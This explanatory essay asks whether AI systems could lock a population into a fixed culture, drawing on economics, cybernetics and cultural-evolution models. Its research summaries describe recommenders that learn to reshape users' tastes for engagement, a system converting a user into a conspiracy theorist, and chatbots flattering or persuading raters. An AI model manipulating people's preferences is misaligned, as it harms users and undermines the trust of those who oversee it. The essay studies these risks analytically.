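# Can an AI-steered population be locked into a fixed cultural state?

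## What would it mean for a culture to be locked in?

Cultural lock-in occurs when a society's practices or beliefs persist and are prohibitively hard for anyone to abandon. Economists gave "lock-in" its technical meaning in the 1980s to explain why some markets stay with one technology long after the reasons for choosing it have gone. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) later adopted the term from different starting points.

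Philosophers who study the very long-run future worried about power. In the mid-2000s Nick Bostrom described a *singleton*, a single decision-making body at the top of the world order that could block any threat to its own position. William MacAskill has since argued, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), that very capable AI could let whoever holds power make their values last indefinitely. Machine-learning researchers started from the suspicion that recommender systems, the software that picks what people see on a feed or a shopping site, narrow what their users believe. Language models extended this suspicion because they learn from what people write and prefer, influence those people, and then learn from them again. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposed that this *feedback loop* could fix a whole population in false beliefs.

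Together, these worries form a sequence of claims: AI systems make people more alike, the culture settles into one state, and it then cannot leave that state. The claims are easier to test as a control problem. A *controller* is whatever steers the population, by design or as a side effect, such as a recommender, an AI assistant, a firm, or a government. The *control cost* is the effort or resources it uses to move people to a chosen state, and the *upkeep cost* is the continuing effort needed to hold them there. A controller may be able to move people to a state but unable to keep them there.

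### Alike, self-restoring, hard to leave

In ordinary use, "lock-in" runs together properties that need separate tests.

Uniformity is how alike people are at a given moment. *Behavioural diversity* is how varied the practices, beliefs or choices in a population are, and *convergence* is a fall in that diversity, whether or not the fall lasts. Stability concerns what happens after a disturbance. An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, to which a system returns after a small push, as a ball nudged up the side of a valley rolls back down. An *absorbing state* is stricter, because a system that enters it cannot leave. A language that has lost its last speaker and left no records is in such a state, because nothing remains to learn it from. The effort needed to leave a state is a third property, which may be high or low regardless of uniformity and stability.

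A culture's diversity at one moment does not show whether it is locked in. Almost everyone in an office may wear narrow trousers one year and wide ones five years later, so a survey in either year would find little diversity even though the fashion changed. A rigid caste order is diverse, with many occupations, rituals and marriage circles, but it is very hard to leave. Each group's place is fixed, and a couple who marry across caste lines may lose their families and livelihoods.

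Sweden's change of driving side shows that a population can escape even a uniform attractor. Swedes drove on the left until September 1967. A driver who strayed to the right had strong reasons to go back, so the convention recovered from every small disturbance. Yet the government moved the whole country to the right in a single morning. The change required new signs, rebuilt junctions and altered buses, which a state could pay for but no individual driver could. A claim that "nobody" can leave therefore has to cover governments, firms and organised groups as well as people acting alone. Forethought raises a case that is harder to classify, in which rulers could easily change their society but never want to.

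### Measuring how varied people are

The usual measure of diversity comes from information theory. Suppose each person follows one variant of a practice, such as one way of greeting. If *p* is the share of people who follow a given variant, the entropy of the population is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over all the variants and the unit is the bit. Roughly, *H* is the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions it takes, on average, to find out what a randomly picked person does. If 100 people split evenly over four greetings, two questions suffice, and the entropy is 2 bits. If 97 people use one greeting and the other three greetings have one user each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits, because a guess at the common greeting is nearly always right.

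Entropy in bits is hard to picture, so researchers often convert it into an *effective number of variants*, 2 to the power *H*, which is the number of equally common variants that would give the same entropy. The even split has four effective variants, while the 97/1/1/1 population has about 1.2, even though four greetings are still in use.

Entropy doesn't measure which variant is most common. If 97 people wear narrow trousers this year and 97 wear wide ones in five years' time, the entropy is 0.24 bits both times, even though nearly everyone has changed clothes. A caste order with four groups of equal size that stayed fixed for centuries would have an entropy of 2 bits throughout. Pooled figures can also mislead. If every household rotates through the same four dinners, the pooled entropy of meals is 2 bits, even though the households are identical. A measurement of diversity therefore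 needs at least one later measurement for comparison, and some information about who does what.

Rare variants matter more than their effect on entropy suggests. The entropy of a 97/1/1/1 population is only a quarter of a bit higher than that of a 100/0/0/0 population, but three people in it still practise alternatives that others could copy. Once all three stop, copying alone cannot bring those practices back, and someone would have to reinvent them or revive them from a record. Whether uniformity is an absorbing state or only a common one therefore depends on the *innovation rate*, the share of people who adopt a new variant in a given period instead of copying an existing one.

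### An urn that settles anywhere

*Path dependence* means that a long-run outcome depends on early, possibly accidental, events. A simple example is an urn scheme that the mathematician George Pólya introduced in the 1920s. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. You draw a ball at random, return it, and add another of the same colour, then repeat this for as long as you like.

If the first draw is red, the urn holds two reds and a blue, and red has a two-in-three chance on the next draw. After two draws the urn holds four balls, of which one, two or three may be red, each with probability one third. (The probability of three reds, for example, is ½ × ⅔.) After any number of draws, every possible count of red balls is equally likely. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) reports that the share of red balls always settles to a value that is equally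 likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so one run may settle near 12 per cent red and the next near 70 per cent.

The share of red balls settles because each new ball counts for less. In an urn of 1,000 balls, a single draw moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But nothing pulls it back to an earlier value. If somebody adds a bucket of red balls, the share jumps. It is then as likely to drift up as down, so on average it stays at the new level without further intervention. The number of balls needed to shift the share grows with the length of the history. Raising an evenly split urn of 1,000 balls to 75 per cent red takes 1,000 extra red balls, and doing the same in an urn of a million takes a million.

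The result is very different if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other. Pemantle reports a proof by David Freedman that the share of red then goes to one half, whatever the early draws were. The extra ball therefore removes path dependence, but only in the limit, and convergence is extremely slow. The expected distance from one half shrinks in proportion to *n* to the power −2/1001, where *n* is the number of draws, so halving the distance takes more than 10¹⁵⁰ times as many draws. A population could likewise be mathematically free to leave a state but stuck in it for every practical purpose, so a theorem about where a culture ends up is of little use without an estimate of how long it takes to get there.

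### When one option takes everything

In Pólya's urn, both colours can survive. The economist Brian Arthur looked for the conditions under which only one does. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where cars have just arrived. Drivers may use either side of the road and have no preference, but each side becomes more attractive as more people use it. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else adopts it, and knowing the drivers' preferences does not help to predict which side it will be.

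His formal model has two technologies, A and B, and half of the adopters prefer each one. The adopters arrive in random order, and each makes one permanent choice. Both technologies have *increasing returns*: the more people have adopted one, the more it is worth to the next person. Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives a version with numbers. At the start, A is worth 10 and B is worth 8 to people who prefer A, and the values are reversed for people who prefer B. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value.

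While neither technology is more than 20 adoptions ahead, every newcomer follows their own taste, and the lead is equally likely to rise or fall with each adoption. When A's lead passes 20, its larger following outweighs the 2 points by which B's admirers prefer B, and they choose A as well. From then on every newcomer chooses A and the lead can only grow, so the state is absorbing. On average, one technology or the other gets this far ahead after a little over 400 adopters. Strength of preference changes the odds. If A's admirers keep choosing A until it trails by 20, but B's admirers switch to A when B trails by 10, A wins two times in three.

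The result depends heavily on how a technology's benefits change as more people adopt it. If wide use makes a technology worse, as when the good dam sites for hydroelectric power run out, new adopters tend to choose whichever option is behind, and in Arthur's symmetrical model the market ends up evenly split. If the benefits of wide use level off, both technologies can survive. The absorbing barrier also assumes that no third technology arrives, no adopter changes their mind, and nobody picks the unpopular option out of curiosity. These assumptions fit technologies better than customs. With a steady trickle of people who switch or experiment, leaving the dominant option would be difficult but possible.

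Arthur (1989) argues in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that once a technology is locked in, ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo the outcome. A small subsidy could have changed which technology won while the lead was still shifting between them. After that, each adoption widens the gap in payoffs, so closing it takes a larger subsidy.

### The keyboard dispute

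The best-known alleged case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, who applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Its typebars jammed when struck in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jamming. Mechanics at Remington finished the layout in 1873, putting all the letters in "type writer" in the top row so that salesmen could type the words quickly. At the start of the 1880s, there were little more than 5,000 of these machines in the United States. Within a few years, rival designs without the jamming problem were on sale, and some had a home row of ten letters that could spell over 70 per cent of English words. Even so, the industry was moving to QWERTY by the mid-1890s.

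David attributed this to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which teachers adapted to the Remington from the start. Offices preferred typewriters with a layout typists already knew, and typists preferred to learn the layout offices already used. Each adoption therefore made the next more likely, which is why he compared the process to a generalised Pólya urn. It also became cheaper for makers to change a keyboard, while retraining typists remained expensive, so makers fitted their machines to what typists already knew. David held that the market had settled too early on the wrong system, citing US Navy experiments of the 1940s in which a layout that August Dvorak had patented in 1932 repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

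Two other economists, Liebowitz and Margolis, thought this proved much less than it seemed to. Their 1995 paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, sorts claims of path dependence into three kinds by what they imply. In the first, an arbitrary start has lasting effects but does no harm, as with which side a person parts their hair on. In the second, people come to regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew at the time. In the third and strongest, which they called third-degree path dependence, people stay with something inferior although somebody knew better and a feasible remedy existed. Only this third kind describes a market failure. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that such fixable errors are rare, because whoever sees the better option can make money by bringing it about.

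In another of Arthur's examples, which Puffert also reproduces, option A pays the first ten adopters 10 each, and the payoff rises by 1 with every further ten. Option B starts at 4 and rises by 3. Newcomers who look only at today's payoff all choose A, though over 100 adopters A yields 1,450 in total and B would have yielded 1,750. If B had an owner, the owner could bring it level with A by paying 6 to each of the first ten adopters and 3 to each of the next ten, about 90 altogether. B would then pull ahead without further payments, and the owner could recover the money from later customers. If the owner waited until 100 people had chosen A, and payoffs kept rising at the same rates, catching up would cost about 510. Whether the market is stuck depends on whether anyone can raise that sum and whether enough customers are still to come.

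Liebowitz and Margolis used video recorders as a real case in which an early lead was not enough to hold a market. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format went on sale there in 1977 with a larger cassette and four hours of recording, and by mid-1979 it was outselling Betamax by more than two to one. In an earlier article, they had found the experiments behind the Dvorak keyboard's reputation dubious. Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies they cited put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, went further and found that QWERTY and its national variants were efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

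The defenders replied that the critics had changed the subject. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, judged the critics' classification to be of limited use for studying history and misleading for policy. Puffert observed that most cases in the literature involve people who could not foresee the payoffs, which rules out a remedy from the start. He also noted that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's account of who taught typing.

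The critics have the stronger case on the keyboard, because the evidence that the world types on a seriously inferior layout is weak. But David's mechanism does not need that evidence, since people can coordinate on a good layout in the same way as on a bad one. The optimism about remedies also depends on ownership. Sony and its rivals could spend money early because they expected to earn it back. Nobody owns a greeting, a grammar or a rule about whom people may marry, so nobody can pay people to abandon it first and collect from those who follow. Fixable errors should therefore last longer in a culture than in a market for video recorders. An AI assistant that most of a population consults would alter this, because its operator could coordinate or obstruct a change that no user could start alone.

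A culture is locked in if people stay in it because of what they would lose by leaving, whether or not staying is efficient. Liebowitz and Margolis would also say that staying is efficient when people would lose more than they gain by leaving. That may be good economics, but it does not help those people get out.

### Side effect, persuasion, enforcement

Steering by *side effect* occurs when a controller moves the population while pursuing some other aim, much as QWERTY became the standard keyboard layout without anyone setting out to make it so. A recommender that ranks songs by expected clicks may lead listeners to the same few hundred artists, although its owner does not care what they listen to. Such steering has no control cost beyond that of running the product, but nobody will deliberately push people back if they drift away.

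In *deliberate persuasion*, the controller chooses a target state and tries to move people towards it by changing what they see or hear, while they stay free to refuse. Advertisers and political campaigns do this, and so would a company that told its chatbot to favour one side of a dispute. Persuasion takes more effort when there are more people to persuade and when their views have to change more. Its effect fades when the effort stops, unless the new state is an attractor.

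*Enforcement* changes people's options through penalties, bans or the removal of alternatives. It can work on people who remain unconvinced, as it did on Swedes who wanted to keep driving on the left. The expense usually comes afterwards. If a share *m* of a population of *N* people takes up something new each year, and finding and bringing back each one costs *c*, the upkeep is *m* × *N* × *c* a year. In a country of ten million with an innovation rate of 1 per cent, the controller has to bring back 100,000 people every year for as long as it wants the state to last. Sweden spends almost nothing on this, because oncoming traffic corrects anyone who tries driving on the left. Private beliefs have no similar built-in correction, so a controller who wants to hold one in place has to supply it.

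Evidence about one kind of steering is weak evidence about another. If a recommender makes people's tastes more alike, that doesn't show that its owner could choose those tastes. A chatbot may shift opinions in an experiment without the effect lasting a month, and a censor may empty the bookshops without changing anyone's mind. However, the same system can move from one kind of steering to another. A firm may notice that its product has been unintentionally influencing people for years, and begin to choose the direction. This could take few additional resources, since people already use the product.

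## Why might an optimising system make people more alike?

There are two separate arguments that a recommender optimised for clicks will make its users more alike as a side effect. The first is that the system scores better once its users have changed in a certain way, so training favours whatever changes them that way. The second is that giving many people the same input gradually erases the differences between them, even if the system has no incentive to change them.

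### Predictability and diversity

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the incentive argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Social media companies typically design their feeds to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown. Russell argued that an algorithm can raise click-through more by changing a user's tastes, so that their clicks become easier to predict, than by finding items that suit the tastes they already have. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so he expected feeds to push users towards the extremes.

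Suppose a user chooses repeatedly between A and B, and a recommender tries to predict each choice. If the user picks A 60 per cent of the time, the recommender does best by always guessing A, which is right 60 per cent of the time. If it shifts the user to picking A 95 per cent of the time, the same guess is right 95 per cent of the time. Shifting the user to 5 per cent works just as well, because guessing B is then right 95 per cent of the time.

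Predictable people therefore need not be alike. If all users start at 60 per cent, the pooled entropy of their choices is 0.97 bits. Moving everyone to 95 per cent reduces it to 0.29 bits. But if half the users go to 95 per cent and half to 5 per cent, A and B are equally common overall, and the pooled entropy rises to 1 bit even though each user has become far easier to predict. A standard identity in information theory separates the two effects:

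*H*(choice) = *H*(choice | person) + *I*(choice; person)

The first term on the right is the average entropy of each person's own choices, and the second is how much knowing who is choosing reduces uncertainty about the choice. In the polarised population, the terms are 0.29 and 0.71 bits. Russell's incentive reduces the first term but does not determine the second.

Whether people become more alike may depend on where they start. If larger changes are harder to bring about, users who all begin at 60 per cent will move to 95, which is nearer than 5, and the population converges. If half begin at 60 and half at 40, the smallest changes move the first group to 95 and the second to 5, and the population polarises. Whether the recommender can tell its users apart also matters. One that shows everybody the same item would be right only half the time in the polarised population, so it would score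 better if people were alike, an advantage that personalisation removes.

Russell wrote as though feeds were already changing people in this way, but the incentive alone does not show that they are. Changing people's tastes is slow and uncertain, while matching their existing tastes raises clicks immediately, so an algorithm could improve its click rate for years mostly by matching.

### Hidden incentives

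Whether a system acts on an incentive also depends on how its designers train it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied algorithms that can improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. Such changes can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers crash less often. They call an incentive "hidden" if acting on it would raise the algorithm's score but the algorithm does not learn to do so. The incentive to make tomorrow's users easier to predict should be hidden from a recommender that learns only from the next click, because its training does not reward it for that later effect.

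They built very small tests to see whether short-horizon training hides the incentive. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Guessing zero for each is best in the current round, but a guess above 0.5 for one makes the other easier to predict in the next round. In another, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next, so a learner that counts only the current round should always defect.

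Ordinary short-horizon learners passed both tests almost every time. But with population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, large populations often learned to cooperate. Each learner was still short-sighted, but the ones that happened to cooperate collected more points, so the selection step copied them. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed even without such selection, cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation, which scored 0, and defection follow defection, which scored −½. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection.

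A company can introduce the same kind of selection without noticing. If it tries several versions of a feed for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks, it rewards effects that take a month to appear, even if each version learns only from the next click.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Showing a user an article always raised that type of user's interest in the topic, and how often users came back depended on how much the top article interested them. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of one type of user. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and changed both the audience and its interests faster. Among learners with more than 60 per cent accuracy, those trained this way also produced more change than others with the same accuracy.

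The simulation's rules guarantee some drift, so the informative result is the difference that the training method made. The uniform audience is also weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because it arose largely from other types of user no longer visiting. Leaving a platform doesn't change a person's tastes, so society may be as divided as before even if the site's remaining users all agree.

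The researchers also tried a remedy that rotates learners among copies of the environment, so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. This removed most of the unwanted behaviour in the small tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

### Forecasting and penalising shifts in taste

A firm could instead try to predict how a recommender will change people before releasing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model infers a user's tastes and predicts their next choice. Feeding its predictions back in as if they were real choices gives a forecast of how tastes would develop under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

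Nobody can observe a real person's tastes directly, so the researchers tested the method on simulated users. Each taste was a direction on a circle. Users tended to choose items pointing the same way as their tastes, and they drifted towards tastes that the feed made convenient to hold. Their tastes began clustered around 130 degrees. One recommender used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to maximise long-term engagement. It moved users' tastes away from where they started and into one region of the circle. A recommender that maximised short-term engagement had a similar but much weaker effect.

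Much of this convergence came from the set-up. The users were alike to begin with, and the researchers had made people's choices less random around two points, at 80 and 270 degrees, so any system that gains from predictability had an incentive to steer users towards them. Users who started out scattered around the whole circle might have ended up in two groups. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose conditions in which the long-horizon system would act on its incentives. But they also give a reason to expect convergence outside the simulation: some tastes may be easier to satisfy in anybody, for instance because more content exists for them.

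To discourage such shifts, they added two terms to the training objective. One measures how well the chosen items would have suited the user's starting tastes. The other measures how well those items would have suited the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. The table gives the average score per user over each simulated run. Some sums differ slightly because of rounding.

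| Recommender | Engagement under current tastes | Value under starting tastes | Value under tastes formed by random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by leading people to items they would originally have valued slightly below zero. The penalty kept their tastes much closer to where they began, but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. The paper describes engagement as only slightly lower, though a company that depends on advertising would probably consider the loss large. Oddly, the short-horizon recommender's engagement rose with the penalty.

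These figures assume full knowledge of how the users behave. When the researchers trained the long-horizon recommender on their learned model instead, the penalty still raised the true sum from 3.36 to 15.52. However, the learned model's estimate for the unpenalised version was 7.17, more than twice the true value. A firm that relied on these estimates would have ranked the two versions correctly but badly underestimated the harm.

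### When preferences can change

The penalty treats a person's earlier tastes as a standard for judging later ones, which is a contestable choice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises the alternatives. In the usual mathematical model of an AI system's decisions, taking action *a* in state *s* and reaching state *s*′ earns a fixed reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′). In the paper's version, the reward is *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), where θ represents the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the system's actions can change. Somebody then has to decide which θ to use when evaluating each step.

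Recommenders that learn from clicks in effect use whatever preferences the person has at the moment of clicking. The paper's example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories and rates his first exposure to them at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. Over three steps the total is +100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. More generally, the paper proves that in simple settings with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change between them, a system with a long enough horizon will bring about the change if it raises the long-run average reward above anything attainable without it.

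Shortening the horizon over which a system optimises rules out influence that takes many steps or is rewarded late. It can also create an incentive to use clickbait, which wins a click today but loses the user's trust later, after the short horizon has ended. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Judging everything by the person's original preferences can produce what Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in", although it looks safer because the system gets no direct credit for changing those preferences. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the designers recorded his preferences, the system's best policy is to keep him one and to draw him back if he loses interest by chance, which makes his beliefs an attractor in control terms. Recording his preferences again later may not help, because by then he would ask for more of the same.

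The incentive argument comes closest to lock-in when a system holds every user to their own starting preferences. Such a system would not make people more alike. It would preserve whatever diversity existed at the start and keep their differences in place.

The paper compares eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts. They include the person's final self, the selves they would have had without the AI, and a rule that every possible self must find the outcome at least as good as doing without the system. Each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy. Judging by the final self is especially permissive, and the authors liken it to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers. A chatbot can score well by flattering or persuading its raters.

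The model has only one person, so it cannot show whether a population would become more alike. That would depend on whether the most rewarding θ is the same for everyone.

### Ashby's law of experience

The argument that doesn't rely on an incentive comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) describes a "law of Experience", which has attracted far less attention than his law of requisite variety, about how much variety a regulator needs.

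In Ashby's determinate machines, the present state and the input fix the next state. Different states can lead to the same successor, so variety, the number of distinct states in a set of machines, can fall but never rise. In one of his examples, A turns into B, B turns into C, and C stays as it is. Ten machines spread over all three states occupy only B and C after one step, and only C after two. If each of a large number of states leads to a successor picked at random, about 37 per cent of the states disappear at the first step.

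The law of experience adds a changing input. For example, many identical machines might be spread over six states, A to F. Under the first input setting, those that start in A, B or D end up in D, and the rest end up in E. The operator then changes the setting for all of them at once, and both groups move to B. Each machine's state now depends on the inputs it has received and no longer on where it started. Ashby suggested that something similar may happen when strongly individual boys go through the same school and come out with its manners, but he left the question of how much of that effect the law explains to further research.

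Even a determinate machine need not lose variety, because no two states ever merge if each has a different successor. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby makes the related claim that all isolated determinate systems move towards equilibrium, but the essay *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* calls this an overstatement. It gives the counterexample of chaotic systems that obey the laws of frictionless motion and can pass through essentially all their possible states. Machines that have become identical may also still be changing, because they could be going through the same cycle in step, as when everyone in an office switches between wide and narrow trousers at the same time.

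### Do people meet the conditions?

Unlike copies of one machine, people in the same state can respond differently to the same input. A speech may win over one undecided voter and repel another. Chance also affects what people do. Suppose that each month a shared playlist converts 10 per cent of the listeners who do not yet follow the style it promotes, while 5 per cent of that style's followers switch at random to another. The share of followers settles at 10/(10 + 5), or two thirds. After three years a listener's original taste has almost no bearing on their present one, much as Ashby's law would suggest, but a third of listeners still follow other styles.

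Personalised output departs furthest from the condition that everyone receives the same input. If a feed plays jazz to people who like jazz and opera to people who like opera, the input depends on where each listener started, and the feed maintains a difference that a common playlist might erase. Each listener and their feed can be treated as a single machine. If those machines were identical and determinate, their variety could not rise, but it might stop falling when one state was left for each taste that sustains itself.

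AI assistants resemble Ashby's school more closely. Many people put similar questions to the same model, and a new version can reach all of them within days, much like the simultaneous change in his example. The answers still vary with the wording of the question, the user's history and chance. A system that tailors its output more closely can better push each user towards the nearer extreme, as Russell's argument requires, but it also gives users less of the common input that Ashby's law depends on.

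A 2026 proposal, the "hypernetic law of experience", drops most of Ashby's conditions. It holds that repeated optimisation of any adaptive system tends to reduce the system's variety and leave it brittle when circumstances change. Inputs need only push in a consistent direction, and the system need not be determinate, on the grounds that optimisation makes it more nearly so. The proposal rests on an equation in which a pressure λ reduces variety at each step and novelty η replenishes it. The simplest equation of this kind is

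*V*(*t* + 1) = (1 − λ) *V*(*t*) + η

If λ and η are constant, variety settles at η/λ. For example, if each year the pressure removes a tenth of the variety and novelty adds 0.2 bits, variety settles at 2 bits, or four effective variants. Doubling the novelty raises this to 4 bits, or sixteen effective variants.

An equation like this can help track the balance between pressure and novelty, but it assumes both instead of deriving them from how people or algorithms behave. The proposal uses λ for both optimisation and convergence, so optimisation reduces variety by definition. It also treats a forecast that about half of the world's languages will be gone by 2100 as a sign of strong pressure and weak novelty, so the forecast cannot also count as evidence for the law. The recommender that sends half its users to 95 per cent and half to 5 per cent optimises successfully while the pooled entropy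 of their choices rises, which the equation could fit only by counting polarisation as novelty.

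## Do models of cultural change settle into one state and stay there?

Population geneticists worked out long ago how copying alone can destroy variety. Archaeologists and anthropologists later applied the geneticists' models to practices that people learn from one another. The models contain no AI, so they give a baseline for how much uniformity to expect when nobody is steering, and for how much a controller would have to do to produce more uniformity than that.

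In the Wright–Fisher model, each of *N* people holds one variant of a practice that has no value in itself. *Turnover Rate of Popularity Charts in Neutral Models* (2011) gives shoe brands, dog breeds and names as examples. In each round, which geneticists call a generation, every person adopts a new variant with probability μ, the innovation rate, and otherwise copies a random person from the previous round.

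If μ is zero, only chance changes the variants' shares. Some people happen to attract several imitators and others attract none, so each variant's share drifts up and down, and a variant that falls to zero can't return because nobody is left to copy it. Eventually only one variant remains, and that state is absorbing. A variant's chance of being the survivor equals its starting share. Drift is slower in a larger population, but one variant still takes over in the end, as Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty explain in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022). From an even split between two variants, this takes about 1.4*N* rounds on average. For 10,000 people who choose once a year, that is about 14,000 years.

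### A trickle of innovation

When the innovation rate μ is above zero, no state is absorbing, because someone can always introduce a new variant. The population instead approaches a balance where, on average, people introduce new variants as fast as drift removes existing ones.

To find that balance, let *F* be the probability that two randomly chosen people share a variant. They share one if neither has just innovated, which has a probability of about 1 − 2μ, and if they either copied the same person (probability 1/*N*) or copied two people who already matched. When *F* has stopped changing,

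*F* ≈ (1 − 2μ) [1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*) *F*]

and solving for *F*, with the negligible terms left out, gives

*F* ≈ 1/(1 + 2*N*μ)

With 10,000 people and an innovation rate of 0.001, 2*N*μ is 20. Two people then have the same variant about 5 per cent of the time, as they would if 21 variants were equally common. With an innovation rate of 0.000001, they have the same variant about 98 per cent of the time.

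The formula comes from the Wright–Fisher model with an unlimited supply of variants, which Motoo Kimura and James Crow analysed for genes in 1964. Geneticists write 4*N*μ because a person carries two copies of each gene. Madsen (2012), in *Neutral Cultural Transmission in Time Averaged Archaeological Assemblages*, uses 2*N*μ for culture because each person holds one variant. In the Moran model, one person changes at a time, as when a new Adam displaces an Isaac in *Random copying in space* (2011), and 2*N*μ becomes *N*μ. If only two variants are possible, as with a yes-or-no belief, innovators often return to the common answer. A formula in *Cultural linkage* then gives a 51 per cent chance that two people match, instead of 5 per cent.

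Even the population with a 98 per cent match is not fixed. Each new variant has a 1-in-*N* chance of eventually taking over, and *N*μ new variants appear per round, so one takes over every 1/μ rounds on average. At an innovation rate of one in a million, the dominant practice lasts about a million rounds. It lasts that long only because new variants are rare, and nothing in the model makes people return to it.

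### The upkeep of uniformity

To hold everybody to one variant, a controller has to reverse about *N*μ departures per round. In the population of 10,000, that is ten people per round at an innovation rate of 0.001, or one person every hundred rounds at 0.000001.

The controller also has to be very thorough. If it reverses a given share of departures before anyone copies them, the missed ones act as a lower innovation rate. For 10,000 people and an innovation rate of 0.001, the formula gives:

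| Departures reversed | Departures missed per round | Chance that two people match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5% |
| 90% | 1 | 33% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 83% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 98% |

The match depends on the total number of departures missed across the whole population, so a controller can't miss any more of them in a larger population. Ten million people with the same innovation rate produce 10,000 departures per round, but a controller that wants a 98 per cent match can still miss only one every hundred rounds.

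It may be easier to reduce the innovation rate μ, for instance by making experiments risky or alternatives hard to find. Another way is to limit whom people copy. Deffner and his co-authors show that if everyone learns from the same *R* randomly chosen role models each round, the population drifts as if it had only *R* members, its *effective population size*. With ten role models and an innovation rate of 0.001, 2*R*μ is 0.02, so the match rises to 98 per cent without anyone reversing any departures. The dominant variant still changes every thousand rounds or so, because an innovator is occasionally among the ten. To hold a particular variant, the controller would have to choose the role models or control what they do. The limiting case would be an AI model that everybody consulted, which would make *R* equal to 1.

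People's own conformity may also help keep a population in one state. When Deffner and colleagues simulated conformity, they raised each variant's number of followers to the power 1.5 before calculating how likely people were to copy it. A variant with 1 per cent of the population then attracts only about 0.1 per cent of the copying. Innovations died out quickly, so uniformity became an attractor that needed almost no upkeep. But because conformity favours whichever variant is most common, it would also make a new state hard to establish, and it would start to favour a rival that passed half the population. Experimenters have since looked for this tipping point in real groups.

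Departures from a settled state can also come from outside the population. In the same simulations, even a little migration between two populations raised the diversity of both. To keep the culture fixed, a controller that suppressed every local innovator would still have to police visitors, books and broadcasts.

### Frozen differences

The political scientist Robert Axelrod started from the opposite puzzle: if people become more alike when they interact, why do any differences survive? The model in Axelrod (1997), *The Dissemination of Culture*, places sites on a square grid, which one can picture as villages. Each has several cultural features, such as language or dress, and each feature takes one of several traits, assigned at random. The simulation then repeats three steps:

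1. Pick a village at random, and one of its neighbours to the north, south, east or west.
2. Pick one feature at random. If the two villages differ on it, nothing happens.
3. If they agree on it, the first village copies the neighbour's trait on some other feature where they differ.

The chance that two neighbours interact equals the share of features on which they already agree, so neighbours with nothing in common never interact. A run stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different, and *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture* proves that every run stops.

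In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) report that runs with 100 villages, five features and 15 traits per feature ended with an average of 20 separate cultural regions. With only five traits per feature, the runs always ended in a single culture. The starting positions largely explain the difference, since two random neighbours share nothing 71 per cent of the time with 15 traits, but only 33 per cent of the time with five. Adding features also reduces the number of regions, because neighbours have more chances to agree on something. With 15 features and 15 traits per feature, the average was 1.2 regions.

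Axelrod's end states are both absorbing and diverse, and they need no upkeep, but they depend on people staying put. When Axtell and his co-authors in effect let the villages' inhabitants move around in search of food and interact with whoever was nearby, the average number of cultures fell from about 20 to 1.1. When they paired people at random regardless of location, all ten runs ended in one culture, although convergence was slower to start. They also pointed out that diversity stays frozen only if the probability of contact between completely different people is exactly zero.

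### A little noise and a lot of noise

People sometimes change a habit without being influenced by their neighbours. Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues (2003) added such changes to Axelrod's model in *Global culture*. They let a grid of 10,000 sites freeze into many regions, changed one trait at one site, let the grid settle again and repeated the cycle. The largest region usually grew, and eventually it covered the grid.

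A single random change can dissolve a frozen border by giving two neighbours their first trait in common. They can then interact, copy more from each other and end up identical. Inside a uniform region, a random change usually disappears because the surrounding sites still hold the old trait.

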